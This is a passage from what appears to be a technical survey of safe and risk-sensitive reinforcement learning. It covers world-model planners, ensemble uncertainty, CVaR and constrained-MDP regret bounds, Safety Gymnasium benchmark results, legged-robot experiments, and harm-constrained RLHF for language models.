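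| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 / 11.4 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

SPOWL has outperformed LAMBDA on every task, though with more steps and easier inputs. The SafeDreamer column probably understates that method's performance, since its best results come from images. When Huang and colleagues used sensor readings, they also adapted the state representation to make the model easier to learn.

SPOWL also appears to earn higher returns than UCP while keeping its cost near zero. UCP's returns were 30.1 on CarGoal1 and 22.7 on PointGoal1 with a cost budget of 5. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different set-ups. SPOWL also used more real steps than UCP, so its higher returns did not come with the saving in interaction that usually motivates using a model. Over all of training, SPOWL's cost averaged 10 to 29 per 1,000 steps, depending on the task, and Latyshev and colleagues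 name early violations as its main weakness.

All the planners above search by random sampling, so a safe plan may exist even when they find none. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) starts from a sampled plan and improves it by solving a series of simpler, convex problems with a safety constraint at every step. The method reports whether the resulting plan is feasible and locally optimal in the model, or that it found no feasible plan nearby. These results apply only to the learned model, so a plan that is feasible there may still be unsafe in the real environment.

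### Why the tail is the model's weakest part

If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening in each 1,000-step episode, there is a 37% chance that a million steps of data contain no example of it. Generating 12 million imagined steps with a model trained on those data cannot make up for the missing example, and neither can fitting a curve to the tail of the imagined costs.

Even when the data contain violations, there may be so few that a classifier can label every state safe and still be right nearly all the time. Liu and colleagues therefore cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and LAMBDA gives unsafe examples more weight. Both methods inflate the predicted probability of a violation. If the true probability is 1%, a well-fitted classifier trained with a tenfold weight on violations predicts about 9%. The inflated predictions are useful for rejecting plans but misleading when the agent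 adds them up and compares the total with a cost limit.

Prediction errors also grow along a rollout because each step starts from the previous prediction. If every step adds one unit of error and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 32 units after 15 steps and 1,164 after 50. Short rollouts limit this growth but cover little of the episode. SafeDreamer repeats each action four times, so its 15 model steps cover 60 of 1,000 simulator steps. A critic trained on imagined data estimates the cost of the remaining steps, which make up most of the episode's total cost and therefore largely determine whether it falls in the tail.

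The optimiser makes these errors worse because it searches for behaviour with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and the model predicts no cost for a hazard it leaves out. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car and two obstacles. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the imagined car drove into that obstacle, the model's next image showed it somewhere else, in a safe position. An agent relying on this model has no incentive to steer around the obstacle.

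A hazard can also be missing from a learned model because the sensors do not detect it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before it overheated. With a model trained on colour images alone, the safety controller failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it always succeeded. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The model trained on colour images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one.

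### What an ensemble detects

Ensembles address only part of this problem. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn similar predictions, and where data are missing, they tend to differ. Seo and colleagues measure

disagreement = H(average of the networks' distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. If each confidently predicts something different, it is large. Their controller treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right and steers away from it. It applies the measure to the state and action together, because the predicted next state can look perfectly ordinary, as the relocated car did. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar transitions passes, which limits false alarms but does not tell anyone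 what share of the hazards it catches.

The measure is designed to ignore randomness, so a 10% chance of disaster produces no disagreement if all the models estimate it accurately. LAMBDA's pessimism accounts for uncertainty about which model is right, but it also ignores randomness in the outcome because each of its models gives only an average cost. It would accept the earlier policy that costs 0 or 250 even if all five models predicted those costs correctly.

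A small set of models can also miss a hazard by chance. If one plausible model in ten predicts the hazard, five models drawn independently will all miss it 59% of the time. Drawing more models makes this less likely but does not correct an error they all share. For example, models trained on the same colour images cannot distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so they can all make the same wrong forecast.

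Better information during training can help with shared errors. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict infrared images from colour ones. Its controller then lifted the wax in all 20 trials with only a colour camera, though often earlier than necessary. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) convert latent predictions back into physical motion and unsafe areas, and check plans against these with a margin for error. They report success rates of 82.3% to 99.0% and no observed violations.

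For the rice, the remedy was a stricter threshold, calibrated on 50 recorded spills so that the controller would miss about 12% of them. With a full bottle, the robot then spilled in 14% of trials with both the colour-only model and the touch-sensor model. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the touch-sensor model allowed pouring 60% of the time and the colour-only model 18%.

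## Guarantees beyond finite tables

Experiments show how a method performed on the tasks tested, while a theorem can cover every problem that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Researchers have now proved such theorems for CVaR and for cost limits without assuming a finite table of states. These results still rely on many other assumptions, and their bounds are often very large.

### What a regret bound says

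Regret is the sum, over K episodes, of the gap between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the agent's policy. A typical theorem bounds the regret by C√K with high probability, where C depends on the size of the problem. The average gap is then at most C/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. With C = 100, the average gap is at most 1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.1 after a million.

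A sample-complexity bound gives the number of episodes after which the learner can return a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound of C√K over K episodes implies that roughly C²/ε² episodes are enough, because a policy picked at random from the run has an expected gap of at most C/√K. Both bounds must hold for the hardest problem in the class, and the versions quoted here omit constants and most logarithms. The numbers below are therefore worst-case orders of magnitude, and a real task may need far fewer episodes.

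### Turning a learner for the mean into one for CVaR

Wang and colleagues prove that optimizing CVaR requires no special exploration method. They start from any optimistic learner, which gives each policy the highest rating consistent with the data and then follows the policy rated best. The agent then either does well or, if the rating was too high, collects data that correct it.

They run this learner on the augmented problem, whose state includes the running total. For each threshold y, it supplies L(y), a deliberately low estimate of the smallest achievable expected shortfall. The agent picks the threshold ŷ that maximises y − L(y)/α and runs the matching policy, whose true expected shortfall is S. Two inequalities follow:

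best CVaR ≤ ŷ − L(ŷ)/α

CVaR of the policy ≥ ŷ − S/α

The upper bound holds because L is never too high and ŷ has the best score. The lower bound holds because CVaR is a maximum over all thresholds, and ŷ is one of them. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives a gap of at most (S − L(ŷ))/α. S − L(ŷ) is the learner's estimation error on an ordinary expected-value problem, and existing theory already bounds the total of those errors. Multiplying a regret bound for the mean by 1/α therefore gives a regret bound for CVaR. At α = 5% the factor is 20, so reaching the same accuracy takes 400 times as many episodes.

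The search over y still tends to select thresholds whose values are overestimated, but this is harmless here because the agent then runs the corresponding policy, which lowers the estimate.

The running total does not raise the bound for a model-based learner, which estimates transition probabilities. The total follows directly from the rewards, so the learner needs to estimate only P(s′|s,a) for the original states. With S states, A actions, H steps and returns between 0 and 1, the regret is of order √(SAHK)/α, which does not depend on the number of totals.

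*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) improves the main term of the regret bound to √(SAK/α), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Earlier proofs got this rate only for continuous returns with a minimum density. If rewards are never negative, the threshold y = 0 has no shortfall and scores 0. The chosen threshold must score at least as well, so its estimated shortfall is at most α. A shortfall between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance in each episode is also about α instead of 1. The remaining terms of the bound still scale with 1/α. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 10%, the improved term becomes the largest only after about 1.6 × 10¹¹ episodes.

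The extra coordinate does weaken the guarantees for model-free learners, which estimate values directly. Wang and colleagues analyse one such learner on problems where each observation, such as a camera image with a moving background, combines a small relevant state with any amount of irrelevant detail. The bound grows with the number of relevant states, not the number of images, but it also contains √|B|, where B is the set of possible total rewards, so B has to be finite. The learner searches through every value function consistent with the data, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is computationally inefficient.

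### Low-rank problems

For infinitely many states, some structure has to take the table's place. A decision process has low rank if

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are lists of d numbers and the dot denotes the sum of their products. Suppose, for example, that every action leads to one of five kinds of situation, and the next state depends only on the kind. Then φ(s,a) can hold the probabilities of the five kinds, ψ(s′) the probability of s′ within each, and d is 5 however many states there are. In a linear decision process the learner knows φ in advance. In a low-rank one it has to learn both lists.

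Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, gave the first such guarantee for CVaR. Their agent repeatedly follows its current policy up to some step and then takes random actions. It fits φ and ψ to all the transitions so far, adds a bonus where the data are thin, and plans for CVaR in the fitted model. Up to logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is

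H⁷A²d⁴ / (α²ε²).

For H = 10, A = 4, d = 5 and α = ε = 0.1, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, the numerator is 10⁷ × 16 × 625 = 10¹¹ and the denominator is 10⁻⁴, so the bound is 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constant factors. A simulator running 1,000 episodes per second would take about 32,000 years to run that many. With the 1,000-step episodes of the standard robot tasks, the bound rises to 10²⁹ episodes.

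The logarithm omitted from the bound is log|F|, where F is the set of candidate models, which must include the true model. For networks with 8,200 weights of 32 bits each, log|F| is about 180,000. The computation needed for planning is polynomial, but it includes a term H¹⁹A³d¹²/(α⁶ε⁶), which is about 10⁴¹ in the example even if every reward is either 0 or 1.

Such problems may need far fewer than 10¹⁵ episodes. The proven lower limit, 1/(αε²), is 1,000 here, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the true one is nearer HAd/(αε²), or 200,000. Useful episode counts lie somewhere between the lower limit and 10¹⁵, a range of many orders of magnitude that the theory has not narrowed.

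The bound also contains A, the number of actions, so it doesn't cover continuous actions. Dividing continuous actions into discrete levels doesn't help much, because with the 10⁸ actions of the four-legged robot discussed earlier, A² alone is 10¹⁶.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, do not assume the low-rank form. Their regret still grows as √K, multiplied by a measure of the model class's complexity and a constant that measures how far CVaR can move when the return distribution changes. For CVaR, this constant is H/α. With H = 10 and α = 5%, an error of 1 percentage point in the distribution function can shift CVaR by 2 units of return. The model-based version again requires the model class to contain the true model. It must also find the best combination of policy and plausible model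 in every episode, which nobody can do exactly for neural networks.

### Guarantees for gradient methods

Policy gradients are closer to the methods people use in practice. Wang and colleagues apply them to the augmented problem and prove convergence to the optimal CVaR at an explicit rate. Earlier results for CVaR gradients established only asymptotic convergence to a local optimum.

Gradient methods don't seek out unfamiliar states, so the proof needs starting states that already cover what matters. For the running total, Wang and colleagues ensure this by drawing starting thresholds uniformly from B, the finite set of possible total rewards. This multiplies the bound by |B|. Their main example is natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix that CPO also uses. With exact values and a table of action probabilities, the average gap after K updates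 is of order

|B|H / (αK).

If the return can take 1,001 values, episodes last 1,000 steps and α = 5%, reducing the error to 1% of the return's range takes about two billion updates, ignoring constant factors.

They also prove that, apart from errors in estimating values, every update improves the policy as measured by max over y of { y − S(y)/α }, where S(y) is the current policy's expected shortfall when it starts with threshold y. This quantity never exceeds the true CVaR and equals it at the optimum, but CVaR itself can still fall from one update to the next. Luo and Delage have a similar result for their quantile gradient, assuming finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a suitable learning rate.

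Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on their small test problem at α = 25%. With both PPO and a simpler policy gradient, CVaR first levelled off near 0.5, the best any Markov policy can achieve, after about 2,000 steps. It rose to the optimal 0.75 only after about 8,000 steps, so a short training run would not have shown the benefit of the running total.

### Does the last policy meet the limit?

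The standard theoretical method for cost limits alternates natural policy gradient steps with updates of a Lagrange multiplier λ. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the method's 2020 guarantee as covering the average over all iterations, for one constraint and exact gradients. The guarantee also requires Slater's condition, which says that some policy is strictly within the limit.

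An average-iterate guarantee covers only a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. The greedy learner in the earlier two-action problem could meet its limit in this sense. The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one people deploy.

Last-iterate methods add a small bonus for random behaviour, with weight w, so that each λ has exactly one best policy. In the two-action problem, the probability of the costly action becomes

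p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 2λ)/w)).

With w = 0.1 and the same starting point as before (λ = 0.45, step size 0.1), p is 0.73 instead of 1, the cost is 1.46, and λ moves to 0.496. One more update brings λ to 0.500, where p = 0.5 and the cost is exactly 1, so the updates no longer cycle endlessly. In this symmetric example the bonus causes no error, but in general it shifts the solution by an amount proportional to w. A smaller w reduces that shift but makes the policy react more sharply to λ, so λ has to move in smaller steps.

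*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rates without strong assumptions about the starting states. Its method also shrinks λ slightly at each update. The table shows how many gradient evaluations it needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, to reach a final policy whose return is within ε of optimal and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε.

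| Policy steps per update of λ | Gradient evaluations | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 320,000 |
| 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 56,000 |
| Enough to solve for each λ accurately | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The rates for one to three steps also require a good initial policy. One of the earlier results that Lu and colleagues list requires 1/ε¹⁰ evaluations, which is 10²⁰ when ε = 0.01. Several of the others have faster rates but assume that an episode can start in any state with positive probability, which is false for a robot that always starts upright.

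The one-step rate also holds for log-linear policies, where the probability of an action is proportional to e^(φ(s,a)·θ). The features φ are fixed, and training adjusts only θ. The features must represent the action values with an error of order ε⁴, which is 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. An earlier result by some of the same authors required ε¹⁶. With 64 features, a well-chosen set of at most 2,080 state-action pairs is enough to fit the values everywhere, but the learner has to know or compute that set. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation as an open problem and have tested the method only on small tabular problems.

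### Violations that cancel

A guarantee for the last policy says nothing about costs during training. Regret theory counts those as well, in two ways. With Jₖ for the expected cost of the policy in episode k,

total violation = Σ (Jₖ − d)

hard violation = Σ (Jₖ − d)₊.

Total violation lets episodes with costs below the limit offset episodes with costs above it, whereas hard violation counts only the excesses. If the limit is 1 and a greedy learner's costs alternate between 2 and 0, its total violation after a million episodes is zero, but its hard violation is 500,000.

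Regret can hide bad episodes in the same way, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted one. For problems with a single decision per round, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (November 2026) proves that this extra reward is at most the optimal multiplier times the excess cost. The costly action above reaches this maximum, since it earns 0.5 more than the best permitted policy, with an excess cost of 1 and an optimal multiplier of 0.5.

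*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) gives the strongest bounds for linear decision processes. Regret and hard violation both grow only as √K over K episodes, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm raises the multiplier exponentially with the accumulated excess cost, and its policy update ignores cost for any episode whose estimated cost was within the limit. With feature dimension d = 5 and horizon H = 10, reducing the average excess to 0.1 per episode takes about 3 × 10⁸ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of actions must be finite, but the bounds depend on it only logarithmically.

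Yu and colleagues also do not assume Slater's condition, which fails when the limit is zero because no policy can be strictly within it. Many other bounds depend on ζ, the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) shows that the optimal multiplier is at most 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 20 when ζ is 5 and 1,000 when ζ is 0.1.

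Even hard violation only compares each policy's expected cost with the limit. The earlier policy that costs either 0 or 250 therefore has no hard violation at a limit of 25, even though it sometimes costs ten times that much.

If the returned policy must stay within the original limit, a learner can aim for a stricter limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this by tightening the limit by a margin, and it loosens the limit when small violations are acceptable. Exploration can also use up the budget. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), the agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability. At γ = 0.99, a 1% probability can change an episode's expected discounted cost by up to 2. The paper's regret and violation grow as K^(1/2+p), and its violation measure lets episodes below the limit offset those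 above it.

### What a neural network on a robot breaks

| Assumption | Where it enters | On a continuous control task |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Low-rank and linear bounds | Torques are continuous |
| Finitely many possible returns | CVaR gradients, model-free CVaR bound | Rewards for progress are real numbers, though costs are often whole numbers |
| Low rank | CVaR bound for infinitely many states | With deterministic physics, n different next states require d ≥ n |
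| True model or values in the class | All bounds with function approximation | A network only approximates them |
| Fixed features | Linear processes, log-linear policies | The network's features change during training |
| Exact fitting and planning | Optimistic learners | Gradient descent may stop at a poor solution |
| Systematic exploration or varied starts | All the CVaR bounds | PPO and soft actor-critic mostly add noise to actions |

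Some of these are easier to fix than others. Rounding makes the returns finite but introduces a small error, and a larger network can represent the values more closely. The requirement for model-free bounds is harder to meet, because every Bellman update of a function in the class must stay in the class. Enlarging the network doesn't guarantee this, since it also adds functions whose updates may fall outside the class.

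Lack of exploration is the most serious gap for CVaR, because a network can't correct its estimate for a combination of state and running total that the agent never visits. Randomizing the starting threshold partly remedies this and adds little computation. UCP does something similar for costs by drawing a new budget for every training episode.

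## Results on hard tasks, robots and language models

Evidence about neural networks that control robots has to come from experiments, because none of these theorems covers them. Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran one of the broadest recent comparisons, on six velocity tasks and 16 navigation tasks. They tested UCP, which penalises only the part of an episode's cost above a budget, against seven standard methods from the OmniSafe library. They trained each method five times per task and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes.

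### Easy tasks and hard tasks

On an easy task, different methods can perform about equally well. In the HalfCheetah velocity task, UCP achieved a return of 3,045 and PPO with a learned multiplier achieved 3,024, both within the average-cost limit of 25. UCP still achieved 3,027 with a limit of 0, so obeying the speed limit barely reduces the robot's return.

The level-2 navigation tasks have more obstacles, and their results vary widely. The table gives return and average cost. "UCP's learner" is the plain Lagrangian version from the earlier CarGoal1 ablation, without the running cost or the tail limit. It was trained here with an average-cost limit of 15. All other results use a limit of 25, except UCP's on HalfCheetah, which uses 15.

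| Task | UCP | UCP's learner, limit 15 | Soft actor-critic, multiplier | PPO, multiplier | PPO, early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah velocity | 3,045 / 14.9 | 3,062 / 0.1 | 2,968 / 146.0 | 3,024 / 17.3 | 2,092 / 9.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 10.2 / 15.4 | 2.0 / 14.0 | 1.1 / 40.8 | 1.3 / 24.4 | 6.9 / 25.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 12.5 / 17.2 | 9.8 / 13.0 | 3.3 / 29.2 | 1.5 / 28.9 | 6.6 / 25.3 |
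| PointButton2 | 9.2 / 15.4 | 13.4 / 21.5 | 7.9 / 31.8 | 2.0 / 24.7 | 7.8 / 25.4 |
| CarButton2 | 4.7 / 16.0 | 6.6 / 16.9 | 1.6 / 32.4 | 0.4 / 52.7 | 4.2 / 25.9 |
| PointPush2 | 6.3 / 10.6 | 13.4 / 15.9 | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.8 / 26.1 | 0.9 / 12.6 |
| CarPush2 | 5.3 / 12.4 | 9.2 / 13.6 | 0.6 / 33.6 | 0.5 / 29.1 | 0.7 / 15.8 |

On CarGoal2, UCP returned 12.5 at an average cost of 17.2. Six of the seven standard methods exceeded the cost limit, and the seventh, PPO with the Sauté penalty, stayed within it but returned only 0.6. On the two level-2 Push tasks, no standard method returned more than 0.9.

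### How much of the lead comes from the tail limit

Much of UCP's lead comes from a stronger base learner. On PointPush2, the plain version returned 13.4, while OmniSafe's soft actor-critic with a multiplier returned about 0. Both combine soft actor-critic with a learned multiplier and an average-cost limit, but the plain version adds distributional critics and ten-step reward sums, which the OmniSafe methods lack.

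With its limit set to 15, the plain version kept its average cost below 25 on all 16 navigation tasks and earned a higher return than full UCP on ten of them, so the benchmark's usual ranking would place it above UCP on most tasks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to UCP, because the limit of 15 was chosen after the fact and some of the plain version's costs vary a lot between training runs. Still, it gives little reason to think that a tail limit raises scores based on averages. The benefit is that fewer episodes go over the limit. When both had a limit of 25 on CarGoal2, the plain version exceeded it in 46% of episodes and UCP in 20.5%.

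Moghimi and Ávila Pires tuned the standard methods by searching over discount factors and critic learning rates, and mostly found OmniSafe's defaults best. But they gave every method only three million training steps on the navigation tasks, which suits off-policy methods better than PPO because off-policy methods reuse their data. Spoor and colleagues gave PPO 35 million steps per run. In the comparison published with CSPO, PPO with a learned multiplier returned 27.7 on CarGoal, almost twice its 14.8 on CarGoal1 in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's experiments, so differences in set-up can evidently matter as much as differences between methods.

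The comparison on the velocity tasks may also be unfair. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested UCP at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 and reported the best return among those that kept the average cost below 25, whereas the standard methods had only a budget of 25. Choosing the budget afterwards raised UCP's return from 3,089 to 3,290 on Ant and from 1,419 to 1,593 on Hopper. They justify this choice by saying that they expect users to adjust UCP's budget after training too.

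A tighter budget can raise return. In videos of the trained robots, the team saw them use up a loose budget by running too fast early on, then slow down. The team suspects that this change of gait makes the robots less stable. A tighter budget can help other methods too. On Walker2d, the return of PPO with the Sauté penalty rose from 2,065 to 3,023 when the team retrained it with a budget of 5. On the 16 navigation tasks, the same change brought no clear gain in return, and the method's average cost stayed above 5 on every task.

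### Different families on one hard task

PointGoal2 is one of the few hard tasks on which researchers have tested trust regions, multipliers, tail limits and learned models. The results below come from four studies with different settings, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | How it limits cost | Training steps | Return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Trust region, limit 0 | 20 million | −1.5 / 9.3 |
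| SB-TRPO | Trust region, limit 0 | 20 million | 2.4 / 18 |
| PPO | Learned multiplier, limit 25 | 3 million | 1.3 / 24.4 |
| UCP | Tail limit, budget 5 | 3 million | 3.9 / 4.4 |
| UCP | Tail limit, budget 25 | 3 million | 10.2 / 15.4 |
| LAMBDA | Policy trained in a learned model, limit 25 | 1 million | 13.3 / 9.1 |
| SPOWL | Policy and planning in a learned model | 5 million | 13.7 / 4.8 |

The two methods with learned models have the highest returns, and SPOWL has the higher return of the two at nearly the lowest cost in the table. SPOWL also did better than UCP on PointPush1, with a return of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, compared with 15.6 at 10.4. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, the two performed about equally. SPOWL returned 10.0 at a cost of 5.4, and UCP with a budget of 15 returned 10.5 at 8.2. An unconstrained planner returned 27.4 on PointGoal2 at a cost of 179, so every method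 in the table gives up at least half of that return.

### What average scores leave out

Average cost doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. On PointCircle2, full UCP and a version that limits only the average cost had almost the same return (43.1 and 43.0) and average cost (5.0 and 4.5). Both exceeded the cost budget of 25 in about 0.2% of episodes, but the average cost of those episodes was 26 with full UCP and 300 with the other version.

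UCP's worst episodes are far from safe on the harder tasks. On CarGoal2, the 20.5% of episodes that went over budget had an average cost of 45.8, so the worst 10% must average at least that much. Training UCP with one fixed budget cut the share of episodes over budget to 3.9% but lowered the return from 12.5 to 10.4.

Five training runs are too few to measure how reliable a method is, however many test episodes each run has. The plain version's average cost on PointCircle1 was 54.9. One of the study's tables reports this figure with an interval of ±1.6, about the width obtained by treating all 5,000 episodes as independent. That interval reflects how precisely the episodes measure these five policies, not how much the result might change with another training run. The 95% interval across the five training runs is ±79.9.

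The scores also leave out violations during training. They can depend on when training stops, because a policy trained with a multiplier may alternate between meeting and violating the limit. Liu and colleagues, who developed SGPC, suggest that unreliable critics can contribute to this alongside the falling multiplier, because the critics learned mostly from policies that violated the limit and may misjudge one that meets it.

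Tasks with the same name can also differ between studies. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, several earlier studies changed the simulator's time step or switched off the random layouts. These include the papers that introduced CAL and the cost-constrained exploration method of Li, Kooij and Spaan.

Finally, the benchmark combines different hazards into one number. In CarButton2, the robot incurs cost for pressing a wrong button, hitting a moving gremlin or entering a hazard zone. A single limit cannot forbid hitting gremlins while tolerating a few wrong buttons. With a separate budget for each hazard, UCP could roughly restrict one while tolerating another. Raising only the gremlin budget from 0 to 25 increased the gremlin cost from 1.7 to 7.1, while the other two costs stayed at about 2 or less. With all three budgets at 15, the return was 5.6 and the total cost was 16.9, compared with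 4.7 and 16.0 for the single-budget version.

### No common test for tail risk

Methods that optimise the CVaR of the return have no shared benchmark. Researchers usually take a standard task and add their own random rewards or penalties. LunarLander, for example, has at least two risky versions, one with a bonus for taking the risk and one without. The risk levels also differ, so the published CVaR values cannot be compared directly.

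Luo and Delage left Ant and HalfCheetah out of their experiments, although an earlier paper by Luo had used modified versions of both. In these tasks the robot can move backwards as well as forwards, and they found that policies could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point. It is then unclear whether the robot is avoiding a risk or has not learned to run. Luo and Delage call designing environments with a clear and realistic risk-averse goal a research problem in itself.

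Cautious behaviour, such as landing on the left, is easy to recognise in their own three tasks, but the agent has far simpler choices than a robot among moving obstacles. A harder shared test would need a real trade-off between mean and tail returns, fixed risk levels, and many test episodes, since even 5,000 episodes contain only 50 from the worst 1%.

### Legged robots

Researchers who build walking robots mostly avoid the problem of violations during training by using simulation, where falls do no damage. Simulators can also run thousands of robots at once, which eases the shortage of tail data.

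In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained 2,048 simulated four-legged robots in parallel to walk at a commanded speed. Training ran for 30,000 time steps per robot, or about 61 million in total, and took about 15 minutes on a workstation with one graphics card. Each update uses 2,048 runs, so the worst 5% contains about 102 runs, compared with one in a batch of 20 episodes.

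Their method maximises the mean return while keeping the return's CVaR at or above a limit β, so it avoids blindness to success. In their training comparison at α = 25%, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar return. Return capping and a distributional version of PPO, which target CVaR alone, learned less from successful runs.

After each update, the algorithm moves the limit β 30% of the way towards the current policy's VaR, so β is not a safety standard fixed in advance. VaR is never below CVaR, so once performance levels off, the policy can hardly ever satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier climbs towards its cap. In effect, the cap determines how heavily the method penalises a bad tail. The method also cuts runs short and uses a critic to estimate the remaining return. The critic estimates only an average, so risks after the cut-off do not show up in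 the tail.

Zeng and Dixit trained robots on flat ground, with random changes to the joints and noise in the sensors, then tested them in eight simulated settings with different dynamics, contacts, noise and terrain. The risk-aware policy had nearly twice the mean and tail performance of PPO. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, a cautious policy also completed its task more often on unfamiliar terrain.

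A cautious policy can be needlessly slow on easy ground, so the researchers trained several policies with different α and let the robot choose between them. The robot tries each one, then favours the policy with the highest plausible average return given the results so far. It settled on the best policy in less than two minutes. However, because it chooses by average return, it acts cautiously only where caution also increases the average return.

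In one of the clearest practical successes for multipliers, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, set limits on energy use and on departures from a symmetrical gait for BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot. They trained its walking policy in simulation using PPO with learned multipliers, then transferred it directly to the robot. BRUCE used about 2.3 times less energy than with PPO that had energy penalties in its reward, and about six times less than with model predictive control, which plans each movement with a physics model. It also walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less shaking.

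The team also compared multipliers with CRPO, IPO and P3O in simulation, and multipliers gave the lowest energy use with fast, stable training. The team still had to choose the energy limit, which they did by tightening it step by step, but a limit in units of energy has a physical meaning, unlike a penalty weight. Limiting the average makes sense for energy, so we cannot learn much from BRUCE's success about preventing rare falls.

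*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trained Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet, under a limit on how often it may break each constraint. The paper enforces this limit by treating violations as terminations during PPO training, then transfers the policy from simulation to the robot. With a 1% limit, a robot may break a constraint in about ten of 1,000 steps, however severe each violation is.

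*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) puts an optimisation-based controller below the learned policy on a six-legged robot. This controller handles both strict and flexible constraints, which engineers can change after training. In the experiments, changing them helped fine-tune the policy and sped up the transfer to hardware.

### Harm limits for language models

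Constrained training of language models builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to the original. The prompt is the starting state, each piece of text is an action, and a full response is an episode. The text so far contains the whole history, so the model does not need a running total as an extra input.

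In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which treats harm as a cost. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and two models learn to score them. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, training then solves

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the helpfulness score and c the harm score. It uses PPO with a learned multiplier, just as in robotics. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that training three models (the reward model, the cost model and the language model) takes a lot of memory and computation.

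Limiting the average is a weaker safeguard here than in Safety Gymnasium, because harm scores can be negative. If 95% of responses score −1 and 5% score 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one response in 20 is very harmful. Lowering the scores of the harmless responses further would allow more harmful ones within the same limit.

A model can meet the limit during training and still exceed it once finished. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for this and adds a guarantee that the finished model meets the limit with high probability. Such a guarantee can account for errors from limited data, but not for harms that the cost model fails to detect.

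*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two further alternatives. RAD compares the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

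Some tests of new algorithms in this area are small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limited expected harm while fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model. The reward and cost models came from the Safe RLHF project and have seven billion parameters each, 100 times as many as the model they scored. The experiment checked convergence by measuring the Lagrangian objective on fresh batches, which tests the optimiser but not whether people would find the responses safer.

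Limits on averages are better suited to other costs of language models, such as computing, where the total bill depends on the total length of the responses. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of responses. It maximises the task reward minus λ(E[L]/B − 1) while adjusting λ, where L is the length in tokens and B is the budget. A hard mathematics problem can take several times the budget if easy questions take less.

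*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, by giving each constraint its own multiplier. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group, so it needs no separate value network.

### CVaR for language models

A harm limit requires a separate harm score. CVaR can instead target the worst responses under a single reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this use of CVaR in RLHF to Chaudhary and colleagues (2024). The objective is

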